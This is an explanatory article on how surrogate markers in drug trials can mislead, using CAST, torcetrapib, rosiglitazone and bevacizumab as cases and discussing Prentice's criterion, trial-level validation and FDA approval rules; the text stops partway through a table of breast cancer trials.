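Patients who got through the first two weeks and responded to moricizine gained nothing from staying on it. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

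These results suggest the first trial may have understated the danger of encainide and flecainide. It compared death rates only among patients who had survived the opening phase and done well on a drug. If starting those drugs was as dangerous as starting moricizine, the published figures leave out about two additional deaths or cardiac arrests per 100 patients.

### Why suppression could not reveal the harm

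Every patient in the main comparison, including those who later died, had already met the surrogate endpoint, because the drug had suppressed their extra heartbeats. Suppression was therefore certain in this group whether the drugs lowered or raised deaths. Its likelihood ratio was 1, so it was no evidence for either effect, and a more accurate heart recording would not have changed that.

Studying more patients would not have revealed the drugs' danger without a comparison group. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the manufacturers already had records of more than 3,000 patients on encainide or flecainide that showed no sign of the danger. Heart attack survivors often die anyway, so a death caused by the drug looks like one caused by the disease. A doctor treating 21 patients like those in the trial would expect about 0.7 deaths or cardiac arrests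 in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, a difference too small for one doctor to notice.

Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not could have misled doctors. Pratt and Moye found that the placebo group had an unusually low rate of rhythm deaths, similar to that of heart attack survivors with no extra beats. The opening phase may have selected healthier patients, whose extra beats were easier to suppress. If so, responders would have outlived non-responders even on a harmful drug, and doctors could have credited the drug with the difference.

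Beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, improved survival after a heart attack, but Maloney writes that this benefit seemed to have nothing to do with suppressing extra beats. A doctor who ranked drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have preferred encainide and flecainide to beta blockers. To find out whether suppression was a reliable guide, researchers had to compare each drug's effect on extra beats with its effect on deaths, as formal tests of a surrogate require.

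## How medicine tests whether a marker can stand in for the outcome

In April 1989, as the safety board was recommending stopping encainide and flecainide, the American biostatistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a surrogate endpoint that extra heartbeats would not have met. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) requires that once doctors know a patient's marker, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve their estimate of the patient's risk. Statisticians have since found this condition very hard to verify, and they now mostly test a surrogate by comparing many trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome.

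### Prentice's criterion

Write *T* for the final outcome, *S* for the marker and *Z* for the treatment. The criterion is:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

The marker must also help predict the outcome, so P(*T* | *S*) must differ from P(*T*). Prentice's version uses the death rate at each moment and the marker's whole history up to then, but the idea is the same.

If the criterion holds, a treatment can change the number of deaths only by changing how many patients have each marker result. Suppose 5% of patients with a good result die within a year, compared with 10% of the others. Without treatment, 30% of patients have a good result, so 8.5% of all patients die (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10%). A drug that meets the criterion would lower the death rate to 6% if it raised the share with a good result to 80%, but would not change the death rate if the share stayed at 30%.

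Prentice's definition is weaker than these figures suggest, because it requires only that a test for any effect on the marker also be a valid test for any effect on the outcome. He thought this requirement would be much easier to apply than a condition on the size of the effect.

The definition also applies to a marker and a set of treatments together. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but it would be a poor one when comparing two cholesterol drugs.

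The criterion is hard to meet even with a marker that seems close to the outcome. Prentice's colleagues in Seattle wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers, which appear years before deaths do. If their definition of "advanced" is too narrow, some women outside it will still die of breast cancer, and screening may change how many. Widening the definition helps, but one that is too broad includes cancers of very different severity, and those in screened women may be less dangerous.

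Verifying the criterion takes a lot of data because it means showing that a difference does not exist. Suppose a trial gives the drug above to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and the criterion holds exactly. Analysts who compare patients with the same marker result will find no separate effect of the drug, but with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and an added risk of that size would cancel the drug's whole benefit. A simple comparison of total deaths in the same trial has a margin of about 2.3 points. A trial large enough to verify the criterion is therefore large enough to measure the drug's effect on deaths directly, without a surrogate.

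The comparison can also mislead because it is no longer randomised. Randomisation makes the drug and placebo groups alike overall, but the drug then moves some sicker patients into the group with good marker results. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's approach ignores factors, such as how sick patients are, that affect both the marker and the outcome. A marker can therefore meet the criterion even if changing it does not change the outcome.

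Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding markers that met his criteria. In one large American trial, the treated group ended up with lower blood pressure, lower cholesterol and fewer smokers than the control group, but without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that reducing a risk factor may take years to show a benefit and may never fully undo the earlier damage. A guide to reporting drug trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

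### Four ways a marker can fail

Fleming and DeMets sorted the failures of surrogates by cause and effect. The figures below apply their patterns to the same imaginary disease:

| What the drug does | Patients with a good marker result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 8.5% |
| Works entirely through the marker | 80% | 6% |
| Changes a marker that is off the causal path | 80% | 8.5% |
| Changes the marker but not the disease's other paths to death | 80% | 7.5% |
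| Works by a path that bypasses the marker | 30% | 6% |
| Works through the marker but adds 5 points of risk for everyone | 80% | 11% |

A marker is off the causal path if it only reflects how ill the patient is. A drug can then change the test result without treating the disease. Fleming and DeMets raised this concern about a trial of finasteride, which used biopsies to test whether the drug prevented prostate cancer. About 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. If the drug prevented only the harmless cancers, it would reduce positive biopsies without saving any lives. However, a trial that counted symptoms or deaths could have required more than 50,000 men, about three times as many as the biopsy trial needed.

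In the second pattern, the disease kills through several paths and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the marker. The 7.5% figure is based on the assumption that the marker itself accounts for 2 of the 5 points separating the two groups of patients. Processes that tend to accompany a bad marker reading account for the other 3, and the drug does not affect them. The drug works, but the benefit predicted from the marker is two and a half times the actual benefit.

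A drug can work without changing the marker, so a trial that measures only the marker can make it look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, dangerous infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers planned a short trial to see whether interferon gamma helped the cells kill bacteria, then extended it to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria, so the original trial would have led them to discard an effective treatment.

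Fleming and DeMets think the most common explanation is an off-target effect, as in the last row. Sodium fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35% in women with osteoporosis, but those who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The researchers concluded that the new bone was brittle. Cholesterol treatments tested before the mid-1990s are a less obvious example. Across 50 trials, they reduced deaths from coronary heart disease by 9% but raised deaths from other causes by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%.

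Researchers often can't tell which pattern applies, even afterwards. Among almost 1,400 patients with advanced bowel cancer, adding leucovorin to a standard drug roughly doubled the share whose tumours shrank, from 11% to 23%, but barely changed survival. Few tumours disappeared completely, some of the shrinkage may not have lasted, and the treatment was toxic. Any of these might explain the result, but Fleming and DeMets call their explanations for such cases speculation.

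### The surrogate paradox

The last row of the table is an example of the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) defines this as a situation in which a treatment improves the marker, a better marker goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. In full, the calculation is:

| Group | Patients with a good result | Other patients | Deaths overall |
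|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 30% of patients, of whom 5% die | 70% of patients, of whom 10% die | 1.5% + 7% = 8.5% |
| Drug | 80% of patients, of whom 10% die | 20% of patients, of whom 15% die | 8% + 3% = 11% |

The marker predicts survival in both groups, since patients with a good result have a risk of death 5 percentage points lower than the others. It is also on the causal path, because the drug lowers a patient's risk by those 5 points when it moves them to a good result. But it does this for only half of the patients, which lowers the average risk by 2.5 points, and it also adds 5 points of risk for every patient. Overall, the drug raises the average risk of death by 2.5 points.

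As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the harm appears only when patients on the drug are compared with patients on placebo. Patients with a good marker result on the drug die as often as patients with a bad marker result on placebo.

The paradox cannot occur if better marker results go with better outcomes, the treatment does not worsen the marker, and the treatment does no harm among patients with the same marker result. The example meets the first two conditions, which researchers can check fairly quickly, but fails the third, which they can check directly only by counting deaths.

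Statisticians are still working on ways to rule the paradox out. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews several. For example, researchers can test certain conditions against data, or study what happens when a new trial departs from the assumptions that link it to an earlier one. These methods help analysts who have outcomes from at least one comparable study.

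### Comparing effects across many trials

HIV research in the early 1990s showed that a marker can predict patients' outcomes well and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and patients with low counts are more likely to develop AIDS. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 major drug trials. Treatment significantly improved CD4 counts in 7 of the 8 trials in which it delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 in which it did not. A favourable CD4 result was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the drug worked as when it did not (7/8 divided by 6/8). If the drug had a 50% chance of working before the trial, a favourable result would have raised that chance only to 54%.

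Statisticians can test a surrogate by treating each randomised trial as a single data point. As *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains, they plot the treatment's effect on the marker against its effect on the final outcome, fit a line through the trials and measure how closely the points follow it. The result is the trial-level R², which is 1 if the effect on the marker perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome and 0 if it does not predict it at all. A separate, individual-level measure describes how well the marker predicts each patient's outcome. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates usually do well on the individual-level measure but less often on the trial-level one.

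R² is hard to turn into a decision because no real surrogate reaches 1 and nobody has a principled way to choose a lower cutoff. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that when R² is below 1, some uncertainty about a new drug's effect on the outcome remains however many patients the new trial enrols, because the relationship between the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome varies from trial to trial.

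The surrogate threshold effect is easier to use. It is the smallest effect on the marker from which analysts can confidently predict some benefit in a new trial. Suppose past trials show that each additional 1 mmHg reduction in blood pressure prevents 4% of strokes, and that 95% of new trials will fall within 20 percentage points of the prediction. For a drug that lowers pressure by 3 mmHg more than placebo, the prediction is 12% fewer strokes, but the range runs from 8% more to 32% fewer. At 5 mmHg, the range runs from no change to 40% fewer, so the threshold is 5 mmHg.

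### Blood pressure as a tested surrogate

Ellenberg (1993) points out in *Surrogate endpoints* that lower blood pressure does not make a patient feel better. Regulators accept it as a substitute for measuring strokes and heart attacks because several large trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents both.

Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) quantified that evidence in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* They found 18 trials that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment and recorded enough strokes to be useful. The trials covered every class of blood pressure drug and about 100,000 patients.

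| Measure | Trial-level R² for stroke | Surrogate threshold effect for stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure, as the heart beats | 0.41 | 7.1 mmHg |
| Diastolic pressure, between beats | 0.64 | 2.4 mmHg |

A drug that lowers systolic pressure by 10 mmHg more than placebo should therefore prevent some strokes. A drug that lowers it by 5 mmHg may well do so too, but the marker alone is too weak to establish that. These R² values are only moderate, even though many researchers consider blood pressure the closest thing to a gold standard among markers. Its reputation also rests on the finding that strokes in the trials fell by about as much as studies of untreated people had predicted, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the lower pressure itself.

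The same trials give much less support for using blood pressure to predict deaths. For deaths from heart and circulatory disease, the systolic threshold was close to 25 mmHg, a larger reduction than most drugs achieve. For deaths from all causes, Lassere and colleagues could not estimate a threshold. How well a marker works as a surrogate can therefore depend on the outcome, even in the same patients on the same drugs.

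The results may not apply to a new kind of drug either. If ten trials of one drug class lie on a line, they show what happens when that class lowers blood pressure. A drug with a different mechanism might lower it just as much but also damage the heart, and the ten trials would not reveal the damage. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets considered blood pressure reliable for judging low-dose diuretics but not calcium channel blockers. Doctors were prescribing calcium channel blockers widely, although no completed trial had tested whether they prevented heart disease in people with high blood pressure. Trials published from 1997 onwards supplied some of the missing data on strokes, and Lassere and colleagues used those trials. Regulators have since met the same problem with newer drugs, including torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and bevacizumab.

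All of these methods require trials in which researchers observed the final outcome. Lassere and colleagues excluded trials with fewer than five strokes in either group, because a trial with almost no strokes cannot show whether a drug prevents them. Without outcomes, analysts can measure a drug's effect on the marker but cannot compare it with the drug's effect on the outcome.

### Approving drugs on a marker

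According to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure or undetectable HIV in the blood, can support traditional approval of a drug. A surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, such as the shrinkage of amyloid plaques in the brain for Alzheimer's drugs, can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious conditions.

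The agency decides case by case, and its table lists each marker with the drug mechanism for which the agency accepts it. Its rule for bone density reflects the lesson of sodium fluoride. A company can use bone density to show that a drug works in men with osteoporosis, but only after showing that it prevents spinal fractures in postmenopausal women.

Surrogates have become more common. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* reports that they supported 48% of US drug approvals in 1995–1997 and 60% in 2015–2017. The FDA's table of surrogate endpoints had 157 entries when it first appeared in 2018, according to *Public Posting of a Comprehensive Surrogate Endpoint Table*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* puts the current number of markers at over 200.

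The evidence behind many of them is thin or hard to find. Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, on 37 markers that the FDA listed for chronic diseases other than cancer. They found none for 22 of the markers (59%), according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024). Some of those markers may still be valid, since the FDA also considers evidence about how a disease works, and a rare disease may have too few trials to pool. But the FDA's table does not give the evidence for each marker, which Wallach criticised in an interview with the medical news service MDedge.

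Britain has a similar gap. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 cancer drug appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. These relied on 37 surrogates, a different set from Wallach's:

| Evidence offered for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
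| None | 7 |

### Earlier access and confirmatory trials

Waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths. Suppose a disease kills 20% of the 10,000 people who develop it each year, and a new drug would cut that to 15%. If a trial that counts deaths takes four years longer than one that measures a marker, waiting for its results means 2,000 more deaths. Now suppose that 60% of the drugs that improve the marker have this benefit, 30% have no effect on deaths, and 10% increase deaths by the same amount. Approving all of them early would still save an average of 250 lives a year per drug.

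That average hides the harmful drugs, each of which would kill 500 people a year until somebody discovered the harm. Accelerated approval therefore depends on confirmatory trials, which companies must complete after approval to show that the drug really helps patients. This worked as intended with flosequinan, a heart failure drug. The FDA approved it because it helped patients exercise, on condition that the manufacturer complete a trial that counted deaths. The trial found that the drug raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

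Companies have often finished such trials late or not at all, which *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes as a major criticism of the program. Patients may then take a drug for years without anyone knowing whether it works. Companies also have less reason to hurry once a drug is on sale.

Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. In January 2025 the agency said in draft guidance that it "generally intends" to do so (Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be “Underway” Prior to Accelerated Approval*, 2025). According to Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, trials that begin before approval are more likely to finish on time. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA has also said it will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory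 trial is not feasible.

Confirmatory trials still reveal problems that earlier studies missed. IntuitionLabs, a software company that tracks these approvals, reports that the cancer drug Tazverik lost its approved uses in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial produced a safety warning. The FDA removes a surrogate from its table if later trials do not show the expected benefit.

### Vaccines against diseases that trials cannot wait for

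The FDA accepts some surrogates when nobody can run a trial that counts the final outcome. Anthrax is too rare for researchers to compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and exposing volunteers to it would be unethical. The agency therefore judges anthrax vaccines by people's antibody levels, under a rule that allows evidence from animals to replace evidence of protection in humans. Researchers can infect vaccinated animals to find out what level of antibodies keeps them alive, so they still observe the final outcome, but in another species.

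The agency accepts antibody levels as evidence that an H5N1 bird flu vaccine works if trials of a seasonal flu vaccine made with the same technology have shown that such levels correlate with protection from illness. This inference is reasonable because the viruses and the vaccines are closely related, but it would fail if people needed much higher antibody levels to resist H5N1 than to resist seasonal flu.

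## What the markers missed for torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and bevacizumab

Torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and bevacizumab each improved the marker doctors used to judge them, but the markers missed harm or a lack of benefit. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, but patients who took it were more likely to die than those who didn't. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but caused heart failure. Bevacizumab delayed the growth of breast tumours without a detectable gain in survival.

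### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood in particles that include low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with high LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with high HDL cholesterol have fewer. The protein CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks CETP raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol.

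Doctors had good reasons to expect blocking CETP to help. It prevented artery disease in rabbits, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. *Unravelling HDL* adds that people who inherit less active CETP have less heart disease. But these people have lower LDL as well as higher HDL, so researchers could not tell which protected them.

Pfizer tested torcetrapib in a trial called ILLUMINATE. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, describe how they randomly assigned 15,067 people to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, or to atorvastatin alone. They planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years. In December 2006, after a median of 550 days, they stopped the trial on the advice of its safety board. The main results, most of them from the American College of Cardiology's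 *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), were:

| Result | Torcetrapib plus atorvastatin (7,533 patients) | Atorvastatin alone (7,534 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dL | +0.5 mg/dL |
| Change in LDL at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dL | +0.9 mg/dL |
| Change in systolic blood pressure at 12 months | +5.4 mmHg | +0.9 mmHg |
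| Major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from cardiovascular causes | 49 | 35 |
| Deaths from other causes | 40 | 20 |
| All deaths, including four in each group outside both categories | 93 (1.2%) | 59 (0.8%) |

Torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), or about one additional death for every 220 patients.

The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium, which tends to raise blood pressure. This effect was off-target because it did not depend on CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

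The rise in blood pressure seems too small to explain the harm. In trials of blood pressure drugs, lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg prevents about 20% of major cardiovascular events, so the 4.5 mmHg difference in ILLUMINATE should have caused about 11% more. But torcetrapib also lowered LDL by 22 mg/dL, which should have prevented about 14% of events. That estimate is based on a figure from Kausik Ray, who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs and says that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL reduces risk by 22% (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). Combining the two effects gives a forecast of roughly 4% fewer events, but there were 25% more in the trial.

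Aldosterone may have done harm in other ways. Patients with a larger fall in potassium or a larger rise in bicarbonate, both signs of excess aldosterone, died more often. But patients whose systolic pressure rose by 2.5 mmHg or less also died more often than those with a larger rise (1.5% compared with 0.9%), the opposite of what the investigators expected. These comparisons are weak evidence about the cause, because they are not randomised and a failing heart may be less able to produce a rise in pressure. Barter and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

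### What other CETP drugs showed about HDL

Other companies developed CETP drugs that did not share torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone. Trials of these drugs help separate the harm torcetrapib did from the question of whether raising HDL does any good.

| Drug | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | +31% to +40% | None | No clear difference |
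| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | No clear difference |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 9% fewer |
| Obicetrapib | +140% | −38% | Outcome trial still running |

Dalcetrapib was the purest test of HDL because it left LDL unchanged, and *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that it had no benefit. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* found events in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo after a median of 26 months. Niacin, which raises HDL by a different route, did not reduce deaths when added to a statin, according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*.

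Anacetrapib did reduce events. The REVEAL trial, published in 2017, compared it with placebo in 30,449 patients with artery disease who were already taking atorvastatin. Over a median of 4.1 years, 10.8% of patients on anacetrapib and 11.8% on placebo died of coronary disease, had a heart attack or needed a procedure to open a coronary artery. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, most of which is LDL, by 17 mg/dL. By Ray's rule, that fall would prevent about 10% of events, so the extra HDL seems to have contributed little or nothing.

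Torcetrapib therefore had a harmful off-target effect, and much of its promise came from raising HDL, which does not seem to protect the heart when a drug does it. *High-Density Lipoprotein* disputes the off-target explanation. It argues that such an effect would have had to raise mortality by about 125%, enough to cancel a 25% benefit from lower LDL and a 75% benefit from higher HDL and still leave a 25% increase. But 75 points of that 125% disappear if raising HDL has no benefit. On the figures above, the off-target effect would then have had to raise cardiovascular events by about 45%, or less if 18 months was too short for the lower LDL to help.

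Regulators now judge CETP drugs by their effect on LDL. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) recommended obicetrapib because it lowers LDL, and the European Commission approved it in September 2026. The approval requires the final results of PREVAIL, a trial that counts cardiovascular events, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). The developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), expects an interim result in early 2027.

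The data on obicetrapib are encouraging but limited. ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid-Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk* reports fewer cardiovascular events on the drug in two trials lasting a year each, but only 123 patients across both trials had an event. In the larger trial, the EU Clinical Trials Register lists 17 deaths among 1,686 patients on obicetrapib and 11 among 844 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% fewer deaths to 65% more, so it does not exclude an increase as large as torcetrapib's. The European agency lists hypertension among the most common side effects. This deserves attention because torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but it does not establish that obicetrapib affects aldosterone.

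Ray told Campbell that LDL is trusted more than HDL because drugs that lower LDL in five different ways have all reduced cardiovascular events. An off-target benefit is unlikely to explain all five. In July 2026 the US approved another LDL-lowering drug, enlicitide, before its outcome trial had finished.

Lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle, is a newer marker with much less support. Genetic studies suggest that it causes heart disease, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 patients, with no change in cardiovascular events. Ray still thinks the particle causes disease, but suspects that lowering it may help only some patients, or only if treatment starts earlier or lasts longer.

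### Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

Doctors usually judge diabetes drugs by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A large British trial published in 1998 found that tighter control of blood sugar reduced damage to small blood vessels, mainly in the eyes and kidneys, by 25%. It also found 16% fewer heart attacks, but that difference could have been due to chance. The evidence for HbA1c as a surrogate was therefore stronger for eye and kidney damage than for heart disease, the most common cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes.

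Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar by activating PPARγ, a receptor that makes the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999. Early trials had recorded more cardiovascular events on rosiglitazone than on placebo, and in 2000 European regulators asked for a long-term trial, later named RECORD, according to *Thiazolidinediones*.

In May 2007, before RECORD had finished, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis of 42 trials with 27,847 patients. They estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%) and of cardiovascular death by 64% (2% lower to 174% higher).

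The result depended on very few events. Adding up the trials gives 86 heart attacks among 15,565 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,282 patients in the comparison groups (0.59%), so rosiglitazone looks slightly safer. The increase appears only when analysts compare patients within each trial and then combine the comparisons. This method is better because trials that put a larger share of their patients on rosiglitazone tended to have fewer heart attacks in both groups.

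Critics had several other objections:

- Many of the trials were short, and their investigators had not set out to measure heart problems, so they may have recorded them unreliably. *Rosiglitazone* raises this concern.
- The increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some other methods of combining the trials, as *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* points out.
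- Trials with no events add almost nothing to an estimate of relative risk. In a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had them in only one group, according to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*.
- In 66% of those 54 trials, a larger share of the comparison group dropped out. If investigators stopped recording events when patients left, they watched the comparison group for less time, which would make rosiglitazone look worse.

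Analyses by the manufacturer, the FDA and others supported Nissen and Wolski's findings, but these analyses used many of the same trials, so they were weaker confirmation than separate trials would have been. In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, and the agency added its most prominent type of warning to the label that year.

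### The RECORD trial and heart failure

The RECORD trial enrolled 4,447 patients who were already taking one of two standard diabetes drugs and randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or the other standard drug. Patients and doctors knew which drug had been added. After an average of 5.5 years, the rate of cardiovascular death or hospital admission was almost identical in the two groups, with a hazard ratio of 0.99, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*.

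In RECORD, the hazard ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no effect and Nissen and Wolski's 43% increase. By a rough calculation, the result was about 1.7 times as likely if rosiglitazone had no effect on heart attacks as if it raised them by 43%. RECORD therefore did little to settle the dispute. *PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* notes that more patients took statins in the rosiglitazone group than in the control group. This could have hidden some harm.

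The evidence on heart failure was much clearer. In RECORD, 61 patients on rosiglitazone had heart failure, compared with 29 in the other group. In another trial, DREAM, 5,269 people with blood sugar that was high but below the diabetic range were given rosiglitazone or placebo. Over three years, 11.6% of those on rosiglitazone developed diabetes or died, compared with 26% on placebo. But 14 people on rosiglitazone developed heart failure, compared with 2 on placebo.

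Rosiglitazone probably causes heart failure because activating PPARγ makes the kidneys retain salt and water. The extra fluid increases the volume of blood the heart has to pump, and a weak heart may not cope. A blood sugar test cannot detect this. Pioglitazone, which activates the same receptor, caused heart failure too. In a trial of 5,238 patients, 6% of those on pioglitazone went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 4% on placebo. Chemists could make CETP drugs without torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, but fluid retention is much harder to avoid because PPARγ drugs lower blood sugar through the same receptor.

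Pioglitazone did not seem to increase heart attacks, so if rosiglitazone did, the effect probably had a cause the two drugs don't share. One candidate is LDL cholesterol, which was higher in the rosiglitazone group in the RECORD trial.

In September 2010 European regulators suspended sales of rosiglitazone, and the FDA restricted it to patients whose blood sugar other drugs could not control. The FDA also asked for an independent review of data from the RECORD trial. The review, by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, confirmed the original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes. The FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift the restrictions. In 2015 it ended the remaining special safety program but kept the warning about heart failure.

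### The 2008 demand for cardiovascular outcome trials

The dispute over rosiglitazone showed that companies could win approval for a diabetes drug without knowing its effect on the heart. In 2008, ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 patients with diabetes, raised a second concern. Doctors used more drugs to bring one group's HbA1c close to normal, and the death rate in that group was 22% higher than in the group with looser targets.

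In December 2008 the FDA told companies to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. The test used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drug's risk relative to the comparison group:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company must run another trial to bring the figure below 1.3 |
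| Below 1.3 | The company generally does not need another trial |

The number of events required depends on the limit, *L*. If a drug has no effect on the heart and the trial has two equal groups, the number that gives a 90% chance of passing is about:

events ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *L*)²

This gives about 120 events for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for a limit of 1.3. Nissen and Wolski had only 158 heart attacks across all 42 trials. Companies therefore had to enrol thousands of patients at high risk and follow them for years.

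Four of the resulting trials compared these drugs with placebo:

| Drug | Patients | Relative risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | Relative risk of hospital admission for heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

By the later part of each trial, HbA1c was about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower on the drug than on placebo. Those results alone would have given a doctor little reason to prefer one drug to another. Yet empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%, while saxagliptin increased hospitalizations for heart failure.

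The FDA's limits applied to heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, so a drug could meet the limits and still cause heart failure, which was rosiglitazone's best-established harm. Saxagliptin met them and caused heart failure, which its investigators noticed because they had also counted hospital admissions for it.

In March 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the 2008 rule with broader requirements for safety data. None of the approved drugs tested under the old rule had increased heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths overall. The trials were expensive, but they revealed benefits that nobody would have found by measuring blood sugar alone.

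### Bevacizumab and the growth of breast tumours

Bevacizumab blocks VEGF, a protein that tumours use to grow new blood vessels. Researchers tested it in women with metastatic breast cancer by measuring progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. They can measure this sooner than overall survival, and treatments given after the cancer grows do not affect it. Progression-free survival also seems closer to the final outcome than cholesterol or blood sugar, because growing tumours kill most of these patients.

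In the first large trial, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank from 9.1% to 19.8%. But *Targeting Angiogenesis in Breast Cancer* reports that the median time to progression or death was 4.9 months with bevacizumab and 4.2 months without it, and that overall survival barely differed.

The next trial, E2100, looked far better. Bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months, and in February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for breast cancer. The agency required results from two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, to confirm the benefit. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports these and a later trial called MERiDiAN:

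| Trial | Chemotherapy | Placebo used | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | No | 5.9 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | Yes | 1.9 months |
| RIBBON-1, first group | Capecitabine | Yes | 2.9 months |
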